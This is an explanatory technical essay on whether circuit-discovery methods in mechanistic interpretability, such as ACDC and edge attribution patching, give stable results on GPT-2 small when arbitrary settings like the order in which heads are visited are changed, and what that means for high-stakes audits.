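# Stability of interpretability methods under arbitrary choices, and what high-stakes use of them requires

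## How circuits are found, and which choices should not matter

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal parts. One of its main products is the circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, such as completing a certain type of sentence. Researchers found the first circuits in language models largely by hand, and since 2023 several programs have automated much of the search. The user must choose each program's settings before running it, and some of those settings carry no information about the model. A circuit that changes with such a setting is hard to use as evidence.

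Suppose two auditors examine the same language model with the same tool, prompts and threshold. The tool checks the model's connections one at a time. One auditor's copy goes through the attention heads of each layer (components that carry information from one word position to another) in ascending order of their index numbers, and the other's goes in descending order. The heads of a layer work in parallel and the model adds up their outputs, so renumbering them would not change any prediction. Yet the auditors may well file different circuits, and a regulator who received both would have no reason to prefer either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison with ACDC, a widely used tool, and found substantially different circuits from one ordering to the next.

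### From a sentence to a graph

Researchers first test most circuit methods on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour by hand to 26 of its 144 heads.

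Automated methods treat the model as a computation graph. Its nodes are the attention heads and the MLPs (blocks that process each word position separately), plus the input and the output. Each component adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which all later components take as input, so an edge runs from each component to every later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a graph with 32,923 edges for the same model, so even the graph depends slightly on convention.

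To learn whether an edge matters, the analyst replaces the signal on it and watches the output. This is ablation, and it comes in three common types:

- Zero ablation sets the signal to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, perhaps because later components rely on the signal's average level and zero is an arbitrary value.
- Mean ablation substitutes the signal's average over a set of reference prompts. It wipes out whatever varies across those prompts (which name to output) and keeps whatever is constant (that the output should be a name).
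- Interchange ablation substitutes the signal that the edge carries on another, "corrupted" prompt. For IOI this is a sentence of the same shape with three unrelated names, so that none of them is the right answer.

The analyst also needs a metric for the change in output. One option is logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Another is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next word before and after the ablation. It is zero when the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more.

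Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with all other edges ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues compute it as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score on the metric, b is the full model's score on normal prompts, and b′ is the full model's score on corrupted ones. If the full model's logit difference is 3.5 on normal prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, and the circuit's is 2.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that keep 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

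A faithful circuit may still lack parts the model uses, or contain parts the model does not need for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore added tests of completeness and minimality, and their own circuit failed the hardest of these tests.

### ACDC and EAP

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) is an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues. The analyst supplies a graph, a set of prompts, each paired with a corrupted version, and a threshold τ.

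1. Start with the whole graph and sort its components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the output first, and list every edge that leads into it.
3. Delete one of these edges provisionally. Run the model with interchange ablation on all edges deleted so far, including this one.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph. If this deletion raised the divergence by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
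5. Go on to the next edge into the same component, then to the next component, and stop at the input. The edges that remain are the circuit.

The test in step 4 is D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ, where G is the full model, H is the graph just before the deletion and H_new is the graph just after it. The baseline is H, which shrinks as ACDC deletes edges. Suppose τ is 0.05 and earlier deletions have already produced a divergence of 0.20. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.23, ACDC deletes that edge permanently and uses 0.23 as the baseline for the next one. ACDC therefore tests each edge alongside only the edges that remain at that point, so the visiting order can affect the result. Also, τ limits the increase in divergence from each deletion but not the total, so many small increases can leave a circuit that diverges considerably from the model.

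Conmy and colleagues call the order a hyperparameter (a setting the user picks) and mention one task on which it affected their results. On IOI, with τ at 0.0575, they found a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. With τ at 0.00398, the circuit had 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as a tool for researchers that is not yet mature enough for settings where society depends on knowing exactly how a model behaves.

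ACDC is slow, because every edge needs its own run of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed a shortcut called edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge at once. It takes one run on the normal prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass, which computes gradients (how fast the metric changes when a component's input changes slightly). The score of an edge from component u to component v is

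(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the normal and the corrupted prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of L with respect to v's input. The score is the change in u's output multiplied by L's sensitivity to that change. The program sorts the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k.

EAP scores all edges at once, so there is no visiting order to choose. This makes it less accurate, because the formula assumes that the effect of a change grows linearly. In a small model, Syed and colleagues found that the scores were only weakly related to measured ablation effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG, a variant that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the normal input (five in their experiments). This helps when the gradient is near zero at the one point where EAP measures it.

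### Four kinds of choice

An analyst who runs either method makes many decisions, and some of them can reasonably affect the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit reflects the estimation pipeline as well as the model, and they separate sensitivity to the data sample from sensitivity to the method. A finer division into four kinds helps the analyst interpret a change in the circuit.

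| Kind of choice | Examples | What should happen to the circuit when it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Visiting order, head index, random seed, batch size | No change |
| Sampling | Which prompts stand for the task | A spread that the analyst measures |
| Defensible | Metric, threshold, number of edges kept | Variation within a range that the analyst declares |
| Question-changing | An ablation type that removes different information | A different circuit |

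Nuisance choices, which should not affect the circuit, are a problem for auditors. Chen and colleagues see no empirical or theoretical reason to treat head indices as meaningful, and the same goes for the number of prompts processed in one batch. Random seeds affect methods that learn which edges to keep, starting from random values. Nobody can argue that one seed suits the model better than another, so an analyst cannot defend a circuit that depends on the seed.

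Some variation from sampling choices is normal, as in an opinion poll, because the analyst wants a circuit for the behaviour in general but has a finite set of prompts. Wang and colleagues generated IOI sentences from 15 templates, while Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from a single template. Méloux and colleagues define an edge's importance as its average effect over all the prompts that could have been drawn, so any one run only estimates it. They redraw the prompts at random 100 times and repeat the whole search each time. An analyst who does this can report how often an edge is included, for example in 83 of 100 runs. A low frequency is a legitimate finding, but the analyst can certify little from it.

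Defensible choices are those on which competent people differ. Conmy and colleagues generally prefer KL divergence as the metric because it applies to any next-word prediction task, but they got better results with logit difference on a task about completing Python documentation. The choice matters because GPT-2 small contains heads that make the correct name less likely in IOI, and ACDC did not recover them at any threshold when it used logit difference. The threshold τ has no correct value either, but we can ask the analyst to list the reasonable values in advance and report which conclusions hold across all of them.

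Other choices change the question being asked. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that zero ablation on IOI also destroys the signal that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever produces that signal, whereas mean ablation leaves the signal in place. Circuits that differ for this reason do not contradict each other.

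Some choices are hard to classify. Hanna and colleagues expect mean and interchange ablation to give similar results, which would make the choice between them a defensible one rather than a change of question. Someone who wants an average over names would see replacing John and Mary with Alice and Bob as sampling. Chen and colleagues regard the names as irrelevant to the task, so they count it against EAP that its circuits change with them. Reasonable people can classify these choices differently, but in an audit they need to do so before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can too easily explain away an awkward disagreement as a change of question.

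### Measuring how far two circuits agree

The usual measure of agreement is Jaccard overlap, which some papers call intersection over union (IoU). It is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits of 10 edges each share 6, they contain 14 different edges between them, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. This is stricter than measuring the share of one circuit's edges that also appear in the other, which here is 60%.

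Overlap also depends on circuit size. If a 50-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 100-edge circuit, their overlap is only 0.5, although the two do not conflict. Raw overlap is therefore a poor measure of agreement between runs that used different thresholds.

The overlap expected by chance also depends on circuit size. Chen and colleagues report two IOI circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, found by a search that penalised overlap. The circuits share 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1%, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to chance. Two random sets of those sizes, drawn from about 32,500 edges, would share about 46 edges, an overlap of about 2%. The reported overlap is very low, but about twice what chance would give.

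Jaccard overlap also counts every edge equally. Hanna and colleagues note that the edge from the input to the first MLP is often crucial, so a circuit that lacks it can overlap well with a good circuit and still fail at the task. They conclude that measuring overlap cannot replace measuring faithfulness.

### A stable tool can be wrong

Perfect overlap between runs shows that a tool is stable, but not that the circuit it finds is correct. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with two heads, either of which is enough to switch on the output. The output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the heads' signals and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When both signals are 1, 1 − x − y is −1, so the ReLU gives 0 and the output is 1. A small change to either signal does not change the output, so both gradients are zero. HISP, an older method that ranks heads by gradient, therefore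 found neither head. A thousand repeats would agree perfectly and still miss the mechanism.

Something similar happens in a real model. Hanna and colleagues ran EAP on subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 small reads "The keys on the cabinet" and should continue with a plural verb. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, nothing remained after the program removed the disconnected components. EAP is deterministic for fixed prompts, so an auditor who reran it would get the same useless circuit and might be reassured by the matching result.

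Instability does not prove that any single circuit is unfaithful. Two auditors may find different sets of edges that each reproduce the model's behaviour, but they cannot both have found *the* circuit for the task.

Checking correctness requires different tests, such as faithfulness. As a control, Conmy and colleagues also ran the search on a model whose weights they had shuffled so that it could no longer do the task. Any circuit that seems to perform the task in such a model is spurious. Under zero ablation, HISP and a mask-learning method called Subnetwork Probing found such circuits. ACDC was less prone to this, despite its problem with visiting order.

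## Theory: why the order of deletion changes the circuit

To see when the visiting order matters, write L(S) for the loss after deleting a set of edges S (in ACDC, the KL divergence from the full model). The cost of deleting edge e next is then

c(e | S) = L(S ∪ {e}) − L(S)

and ACDC deletes e if this cost is below τ. If each edge cost the same whatever else had gone, every visiting order would give the same circuit, namely all the edges that cost at least τ. The order can matter only when edges interact, so that deleting one changes the cost of deleting another.

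### Redundant routes

The simplest interaction arises when either of two components can produce the behaviour alone. The toy transformer from the previous section, with output 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) and both head signals equal to 1, is an example. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on it with zero ablation, and it found only one of the two heads:

1. With both heads in place, the output is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1.
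2. ACDC deletes a. The output is 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, which is no change, so the deletion becomes permanent.
3. ACDC deletes b as well. The output is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. The behaviour has gone, so ACDC puts b back.

If ACDC visits b first, the same steps delete b and keep a. Both circuits reproduce the output exactly, but they share no edge into the gate. Lowering the threshold does not remove this dependence on order, because the first deletion leaves the output unchanged.

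In a larger network, each head also has inputs. Once ACDC has cut head a off from the gate, the edges that feed a cannot affect the output unless a has another use in the task, so ACDC deletes them too. One arbitrary decision near the output can therefore remove a whole branch. If each branch has 20 edges, swapping two heads in the visiting order replaces 20 edges in the circuit with 20 others.

The same reasoning covers n redundant routes. ACDC deletes each route it visits as long as another remains, so it keeps only the last one. In a random order, each route comes last with probability 1/n, so two independent random orders both end on a particular route with probability 1/n². Since there are n routes, the two orders agree with probability n × 1/n² = 1/n, which is a half for two routes and a fifth for five. This is a problem for methods that combine runs by counting how often an edge appears,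 because each route turns up in only 1/n of the runs even though it is enough to produce the behaviour.

Someone who wants to switch the behaviour off can't do it by ablating only the reported route, because the other n − 1 routes still produce it. The reported route is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary.

Shuffling the order does not always expose the redundancy. ACDC visits a component's inputs from later layers to earlier ones, and the reordering test by Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the order of heads within each layer. Suppose two redundant routes reach the same component from heads in different layers. ACDC will delete the later head and keep the earlier one however the analyst shuffles the heads within each layer, so the circuit will look stable even though it omits a route.

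Backup components create a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that do little in a normal run but take over when researchers ablate the heads that usually supply the name. If a backup compensates fully, a search that tests the main head first can delete it without hurting performance, but must then keep the backup. If the search tests the backup first, it deletes the backup and keeps the main head. Both circuits perform the task, but only the one with the main head describes what the model normally does.

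### Edges that merely add up

Order can also matter when no edge is redundant. Suppose two edges have additive effects of 0.3 and 0.4 on the output, the loss is the square of the total effect removed, and τ is 0.2.

| Visited first | Cost of deleting it | Cost of then deleting the other | Edge kept | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.3 edge | 0.09, so it goes | 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40, so it stays | 0.4 | 0.09 |
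| The 0.4 edge | 0.16, so it goes | 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33, so it stays | 0.3 | 0.16 |

The interaction comes from the loss, since (0.3 + 0.4)² exceeds 0.3² + 0.4² by 0.24. Whichever edge comes second bears that extra cost.

A squared loss is a fair approximation to the KL divergence that ACDC uses. KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so for small changes in the model's scores it grows roughly as the square of the change. With a metric that changes in proportion to the effects, such as logit difference, the order of deletion does not matter as long as the effects add.

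Order can change the size of the circuit as well. With effects of 0.1 and 0.4 and the same τ, an algorithm that visits the 0.1 edge first deletes it, which raises the error by 0.01. Deleting the 0.4 edge would then add 0.24, so that edge stays and the circuit has one edge. If the algorithm visits the 0.4 edge first, it deletes that edge, which raises the error by 0.16. Deleting the 0.1 edge then adds only 0.09, so the algorithm deletes it too and the circuit is empty.

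When there are many small edges, the order in which ACDC visits them can determine which ones it keeps. If ten edges each have an effect of 0.05 and τ is 0.02, deleting the first four raises the metric by 0.0025, 0.0075, 0.0125 and 0.0175 in turn. Deleting a fifth would raise it by 0.0225, which exceeds τ. ACDC therefore deletes the first four edges it visits and keeps the other six, which differ from the deleted ones only in being visited later. There are 210 ways to choose four edges from ten, so two random orders have a 1 in 210 chance of giving the same circuit.

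When the order of deletion changes the circuit, an analyst can sometimes choose between the results. The two circuits in the table above have different losses, which is a reason to prefer the one that keeps the 0.4 edge. But the two OR-gate circuits are equally faithful and equally small, so an analyst can't use either measure to choose between them.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort these interactions into three types. (This is a different group from the one behind *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.) A component that receives several inputs forms an AND gate if it needs all of them, an OR gate if any one will do, and an ADDER gate if each input contributes separately. They also distinguish between two ways of intervening:

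- Noising starts from a run on the normal prompt and puts in corrupted signals. An edge counts as important if corrupting it damages the output. ACDC and EAP both work this way by default.
- Denoising starts from a run on the corrupted prompt and restores normal signals. An edge counts as important if restoring it changes the output.

Chen, Yang and colleagues built a toy transformer with two heads to compare the gates. Each head sends a signal of 1, except in the ADDER version, where one head sends 1.5. Ablation sets a signal to zero.

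| Gate | Output with both heads | With one head | With neither | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both edges | One at most |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | One at most | Both edges |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | Both edges | Both edges |

The last two columns follow from the middle ones. Noising starts from "both heads" and removes one, which changes the output for AND and ADDER but not for OR. Denoising starts from "neither" and adds one, which changes the output for OR and ADDER but not for AND.

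ACDC and Edge Pruning each find one of the OR gate's two edges, while EAP finds neither. ACDC makes each deletion permanent before it tests the next edge, so once it has deleted one OR edge, it detects that the other matters and keeps it. Which one it keeps depends on the order in which it visits them. Edge Pruning learns by gradient descent which edges to keep, and which of the two it finds depends on its random starting values. EAP scores every edge while all the others are intact, so it misses both, because neither edge of an OR gate matters as long as the other is there.

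Chen, Yang and colleagues derive from this that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness must contain all the edges of every AND gate, all the edges of every ADDER gate, and any one edge from each OR gate. A missing AND or ADDER edge makes the output worse. A second OR edge leaves the output unchanged and makes the circuit larger, so a search for small circuits drops it. The choice of which OR edge to keep is arbitrary, because each choice gives the same faithfulness and circuit size.

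They derive a mirror-image result for completeness, which they measure by removing the circuit from the model and checking how much the behaviour degrades. The smallest complete circuit needs every OR edge and every ADDER edge, but only one edge from each AND gate, since breaking one input is enough to disable an AND gate. Requiring completeness instead of faithfulness therefore moves the arbitrary choice from OR gates to AND gates. Requiring both removes it, at least for these three gates.

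The number of equally good circuits doubles with each two-input OR gate. Suppose a task uses 80 edges that every order keeps, plus 20 of these gates. There are then 2²⁰, or about a million, equally faithful circuits of 100 edges. Two random orders agree at about half the gates, so their circuits share about 90 edges out of 110, a Jaccard overlap of 0.82. Even if the circuit consisted entirely of two-input OR gates, the overlap between random orders would be about one third. An average overlap well below one third would require redundancy among more than two edges, or some other cause.

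The proofs cover only one gate at a time and assume that it feeds directly into the output, because the effect of one gate is hard to isolate when other gates lie in between. Chen, Yang and colleagues also assume that any circuit is some combination of the three gates, but a component whose inputs can cancel each other out does not fit any of them.

### Better searches and smaller circuits

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more thorough search would remove any instability caused by deleting components one at a time. They used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, so the search order could not affect the result, and checked whether the field's usual criteria pick out a single one. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence is compatible with only one value of it, and they asked whether mechanistic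 explanations are identifiable in that sense.

Méloux and colleagues examined two ways to explain a network's behaviour. An analyst can first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do, or can start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network whose activity matches its steps. One of their networks computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Starting from the circuit, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, each with about 536 interpretations on average, which gives about 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation for this simple function. Starting from the algorithm, they found 159 mappings onto the network that were both perfect and minimal.

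Some of these explanations may differ only trivially, for example by swapping what "on" and "off" mean for a neuron, so the totals probably overstate the disagreement. But the 85 circuits are different sets of parts, and the criteria give no basis for choosing among them.

The number of explanations rose with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn more tasks. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small networks trained on Boolean functions, similarly reports that larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits and that simpler tasks left more redundant ones. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly linked to uniqueness. Spare capacity plausibly produces alternative explanations. That would be a problem for auditors, who typically examine a large model on one narrow behaviour.

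Another possible repair is to insist on a minimal circuit, but "minimal" has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) separates four:

- Cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit has fewer components.
- Subset-minimal: no smaller faithful circuit lies inside this one.
- Locally minimal: removing any single component breaks the circuit.
- Quasi-minimal: at least one component is essential, though others may be superfluous.

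Its example is a network that combines five components by XOR, y = v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅, and should output the input x₂. The component v₁ alone is enough, because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, and so do v₄ and v₅. For instance, let v₁ equal x₂, let v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁, and let v₄ and v₅ both equal x₁ ⊕ x₂. The circuit {v₁} is cardinally minimal. The circuit {v₂, v₄} also outputs x₂ and needs both components to do so, so it is subset-minimal, even though it is twice as large as {v₁} and shares no components with it.

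Now suppose the search starts with all five components and tries deleting them one at a time. Removing v₂ leaves nothing to cancel v₃, so the output is wrong. The same happens with v₃, v₄ and v₅, and removing v₁ leaves an output of 0. No single deletion preserves the correct output, so the search returns all five components whatever order it tries them in. The result is completely stable, but the circuit is five times larger than it needs to be.

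Cardinal minimality is the strictest of the four, and finding such a circuit can require comparing a huge number of subsets. It also doesn't guarantee a unique circuit, since the two-head OR gate has two cardinally minimal circuits, one for each head.

### Different edges, same total

The OR gate depends on a nonlinearity, the ReLU that flattens out once one head is active. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that rival circuits should also exist where a model behaves linearly, because a large model has so many edges to combine. For example, if four edges contribute 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the first and last together contribute 0.5, and so do the middle two. These two circuits have the same effect and share no edges.

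Their theorem needs two main assumptions. The first is local linearity. On the prompts for the task, the model's output scores when it runs only circuit C must satisfy

z_C(x) ≈ z(x) + Σ J_e(x), summed over the edges e in C

where z(x) is a fixed reference output for prompt x and J_e(x) is the contribution of keeping edge e. Each circuit's effect is then a sum over its edges, and two circuits with nearly equal sums give nearly equal outputs.

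The second assumption is that the model's top answer leads the runner-up by a margin of at least γ on every prompt. If a circuit changes every score by less than γ/2, that lead shrinks by less than γ, so the top answer stays the same. With a margin of 3, for example, changes of up to 1.4 leave a lead of at least 0.2. Two circuits can then give slightly different scores and still get exactly the same accuracy.

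Chen, Jin and colleagues state in their theorem (A.4 in the appendix) that two edge sets with low overlap are both faithful circuits for the task if their sums are nearly equal on all prompts and the margin condition holds. They argue that such pairs exist by using the pigeonhole principle, under which some box must hold at least two objects if there are more objects than boxes. Here the objects are circuits of a given size, and the boxes are small ranges of possible sums.

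Suppose there are 20 edges, each contributing between 0 and 0.4 on a single prompt. They form 184,756 possible circuits of ten edges. Each circuit's contributions sum to between 0 and 4, so if we divide that interval into 400 ranges of width 0.01, at least one range must contain 462 or more circuits. Some of these circuits may be near-copies of each other. Chen, Jin and colleagues therefore add a stricter condition: if a range contains more circuits than could all overlap heavily with one another, at least two of them must have low overlap.

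The argument is weaker than it first appears because it assumes that the two circuits are faithful to the model instead of proving it. Matching sums show only that the circuits agree with each other, and two circuits that both fail at the task can have identical sums. To conclude that the circuits also agree with the model, the proof assumes that every pruned circuit's scores stay close to the full model's.

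The condition also gets harder to meet with every added prompt, because the sums have to match on all of them. In the example with 20 edges, two prompts give 400², or 160,000, boxes, which is still fewer than the number of circuits. Three prompts give 64 million, which is more than the number of circuits, so a match is no longer guaranteed. In the proof, each head and each MLP is one removable term, so GPT-2 small has 156 terms and fewer than 10⁴⁷ possible subsets. Even with only ten boxes per prompt, 50 prompts give 10⁵⁰ boxes, which is too many. A graph with about 32,500 separate edges has far more subsets, so the condition can hold for more prompts. Matching pairs may well exist when the condition fails, but the lemma doesn't guarantee them.

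Finally, local linearity is a strong assumption for a circuit search. A linear approximation is most reliable for small changes, and a search often removes more than 95% of the edges. The proof also leaves out layer normalisation, the step in which a transformer rescales the running total before it enters each component. Deleting one edge changes that scaling and so alters the effect of other edges.

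The theorem is still useful because it covers the case where matching sums produce rival circuits without any nonlinearity. The gates cover only the case where redundant routes can produce them through nonlinearity.

### How often real models meet these conditions

These results don't show how many of a language model's edges belong to OR gates, or how many low-overlap circuits match the full model on a realistic set of prompts. Conmy and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the OR-gate failure had many easy fixes, but it was less clear which improvements would matter in real language models.

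Chen, Yang and colleagues tried to count the gates in GPT-2 small. They ran each method once with noising and once with denoising. They classed edges found only by denoising as OR edges, edges found only by noising as AND edges, and edges found by both as ADDER edges. To check these labels, they removed one or two edges into the same component and compared the damage on IOI. As the definitions predict, removing a single OR edge did little damage, removing two AND edges did about as much as removing one, and removing two ADDER edges did much more than removing one.

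The OR gates found on IOI also make sense given what the heads do, since nearly all of them collect inputs from heads with the same function. For example, the heads that suppress the repeated name take input from several heads that detect the repetition. AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions. This pattern suggests that redundant routes in a real model are often several copies of one step. If so, two auditors with different circuits might still agree on the algorithm.

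The counts depend heavily on the search method. With ACDC, the three types of edge were about equally common. With EAP and Edge Pruning, OR edges were far rarer, because both methods favour edges with large individual effects and OR edges have the smallest. Edges are also mislabelled when the noising and denoising circuits differ in size. If the noising circuit is much larger, many ADDER edges are labelled as AND. Chen, Yang and colleagues kept the two circuits equal in size to limit this, and judged the remaining error acceptable. Because the estimated share of OR edges ranges from about a third to a small minority across search methods, an auditor cannot use it to predict how much a particular circuit would change under a new visiting order. The auditor has to rerun the search in different orders and measure the change.

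## Experiments that change only the order

The most direct test of order dependence is to run the same search several times, changing only the visiting order. The model, prompts, metric and threshold stay fixed, so a different circuit cannot result from a new question or a new sample of sentences.

### The order in the original ACDC experiments

Conmy and colleagues noticed an effect of order on only one task, induction, in which a model continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. For example, it should follow "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". They used a transformer with two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs, and 40 passages of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). The graph of this model has 305 edges, about a hundredth of the number in GPT-2 small, so order can matter even in a very small search.

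The ACDC paper describes visiting later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, going from the highest head index to the lowest. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe the default as going from the lowest head index to the highest, possibly because the released program differs from the paper's description. Either way, an auditor who wants to reproduce a published ACDC circuit needs to know the order used in that particular run, and "default settings" is not a sufficient record of it.

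### Shuffling the heads of GPT-2 small

Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small with the threshold τ set to 0.00398, one of the values from the original paper. For each run they shuffled the order of the heads within every layer, but still visited the layers from last to first. The shuffle was the only deliberate source of randomness. They did this with interchange ablation and again with zero ablation.

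They kept only prompts that the full model completes correctly, so its accuracy on them is 100%. A circuit gets a prompt right if it gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Interchange ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in every run | 174 | 302 |
| Edges in at least one run | 608 | 6,951 |
| Average circuit size | 353 | 2,195 |
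| Average accuracy | 90.75% | 87.5% |

Under interchange ablation, about half of an average circuit (174 of 353 edges) was the same in every run, and the other half depended on the order. This is much more overlap than chance would produce, since two random sets of 353 edges from the roughly 32,500 in the graph would share about four. No circuit included any of the other 98% of the graph's edges, while 434 edges were kept under some orders and deleted under others.

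An auditor could treat the 174 edges as the part of the result that survived this test. The excluded edges need more caution, since an edge can be missing from every circuit because it belongs to a redundant route that all the tested orders happened to delete.

The 174 edges common to all runs are 29% of the 608 that appeared in any run. This ratio is a much stricter measure than the Jaccard overlap between two circuits, though the two are easy to confuse. Each additional run can shrink the common set or enlarge the total, so more runs can lower the ratio but never raise it. An edge that appears in 90% of runs has only a 12% chance of appearing in all of 20 independent runs.

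In the same paper, Chen, Jin and colleagues also ran DiscoGP, which starts from random values and learns which edges to keep. Its first two IOI circuits shared 292 of 1,576 edges, or 18.5%. After 20 runs, only 20 of 6,560 edges, or 0.3%, appeared in every circuit. The percentage fell because more runs were compared, not because the method became less stable.

To interpret the 29%, we therefore need to know how many orders Chen, Jin and colleagues tried, but they don't say. (The 20 runs are for DiscoGP.) They report average sizes of 353.4 and 2,194.7 edges. If both kinds of ablation had the same number of runs, there were at least seven, because no smaller number gives both averages after rounding to one decimal place.

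The totals also allow a rough estimate of the overlap between two circuits. An average circuit contains the 174 common edges and about 179 of the 434 disputed ones, so a disputed edge appears in 41% of runs on average. If each disputed edge appeared independently in 41% of runs, two circuits would share

174 + 434 × 0.41² ≈ 248 edges

out of about 459 in either, a Jaccard overlap of 0.54. With only seven runs, the estimate falls to about 0.49. It rises if some disputed edges appear much more often than others. A typical pair of orders therefore probably agreed on at least half of their combined edges, which is considerably better than 29% suggests but still a poor basis for listing the edges in a safety case.

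The same calculation for zero ablation gives 0.24, or 0.16 with seven runs. This doesn't show that zero ablation is inherently less stable, because Chen, Jin and colleagues used the same threshold for both ablation types, and the circuits under zero ablation were six times as large. Separating the effect of ablation type from that of size would require comparing circuits of equal size.

### Accuracy across orders

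Chen, Jin and colleagues report that reordering the heads does not significantly harm the quality of the circuits. They give the worst run for DiscoGP, but only average accuracy for ACDC. An average of 91% could come from runs that all score close to 91%, or from several good runs and one bad one. In the second case, an auditor would have a reason to reject the bad circuit, which would remove some of the disagreement.

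Accuracy is also a coarse measure for comparing circuits. A circuit counts as correct if it ranks the right name above the other, even if its probabilities are far from the full model's. ACDC is designed to limit KL divergence, so the final KL divergence of each run would be a better guide to whether some orders lead to better circuits.

The original ACDC circuit at this threshold had 443 edges, compared with an average of 353 in the reordering test. Chen, Jin and colleagues also used different prompts, with a mixture of templates instead of a single one, so the gap can't be attributed to order.

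### Repeating a run in the same order

A reordering test also needs a control in which the analyst runs the same order twice, because some of the variation might come from the computer's arithmetic rather than the change in order. Chen, Jin and colleagues report no such control.

Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and some programs do not fix the order of these additions, so two runs with identical settings can give slightly different outputs. Changing the batch size can also change the outputs slightly, because it changes how the program groups the additions.

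These differences are usually tiny, but ACDC turns each measurement into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the measurements for 1,000 edges are spread evenly between 0.003 and 0.005, and rounding can shift each one by up to one millionth. With a threshold of 0.00398, about one edge will be close enough for rounding to change the decision. That decision also changes the baseline for every later edge, so one changed decision can lead to others.

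Rounding seems unlikely to have caused most of the 434 disputed edges, but only a control can show how many it did cause. A simple control would run each of ten orders twice. If the two runs of each order always match, the variation between orders comes from the order. If they overlap by only 0.9, part of the apparent order effect is numerical noise, and the analyst should fix that before drawing conclusions about the model.

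The experiment takes little compute for a model of this size. One of Conmy and colleagues' IOI searches took eight minutes on a single GPU, using a coarser graph that did not separate the three inputs of each head. Twenty runs like that would take less than three hours. Searches that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours each, so the same experiment would take much longer for large circuits.

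### Orders, models and tasks left untested

The reordering test covers one task, one model and one threshold. Chen, Jin and colleagues used GPT-2 small because it was the only model supported by all the methods they compared. They also studied Pythia-160M, another small language model, but only with DiscoGP. Their ACDC result therefore does not show how much order matters in a model hundreds of times larger, or on a task less regular than IOI.

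Even for GPT-2 small, the test covers only some possible orders. Chen, Jin and colleagues always kept the later layers first, so they could have missed redundant routes that start in different layers. A stricter test would also shuffle each component's incoming edges across layers. The 174 common edges are therefore an upper limit on the number that would be kept under every permitted order.

### Checking each circuit separately from the search

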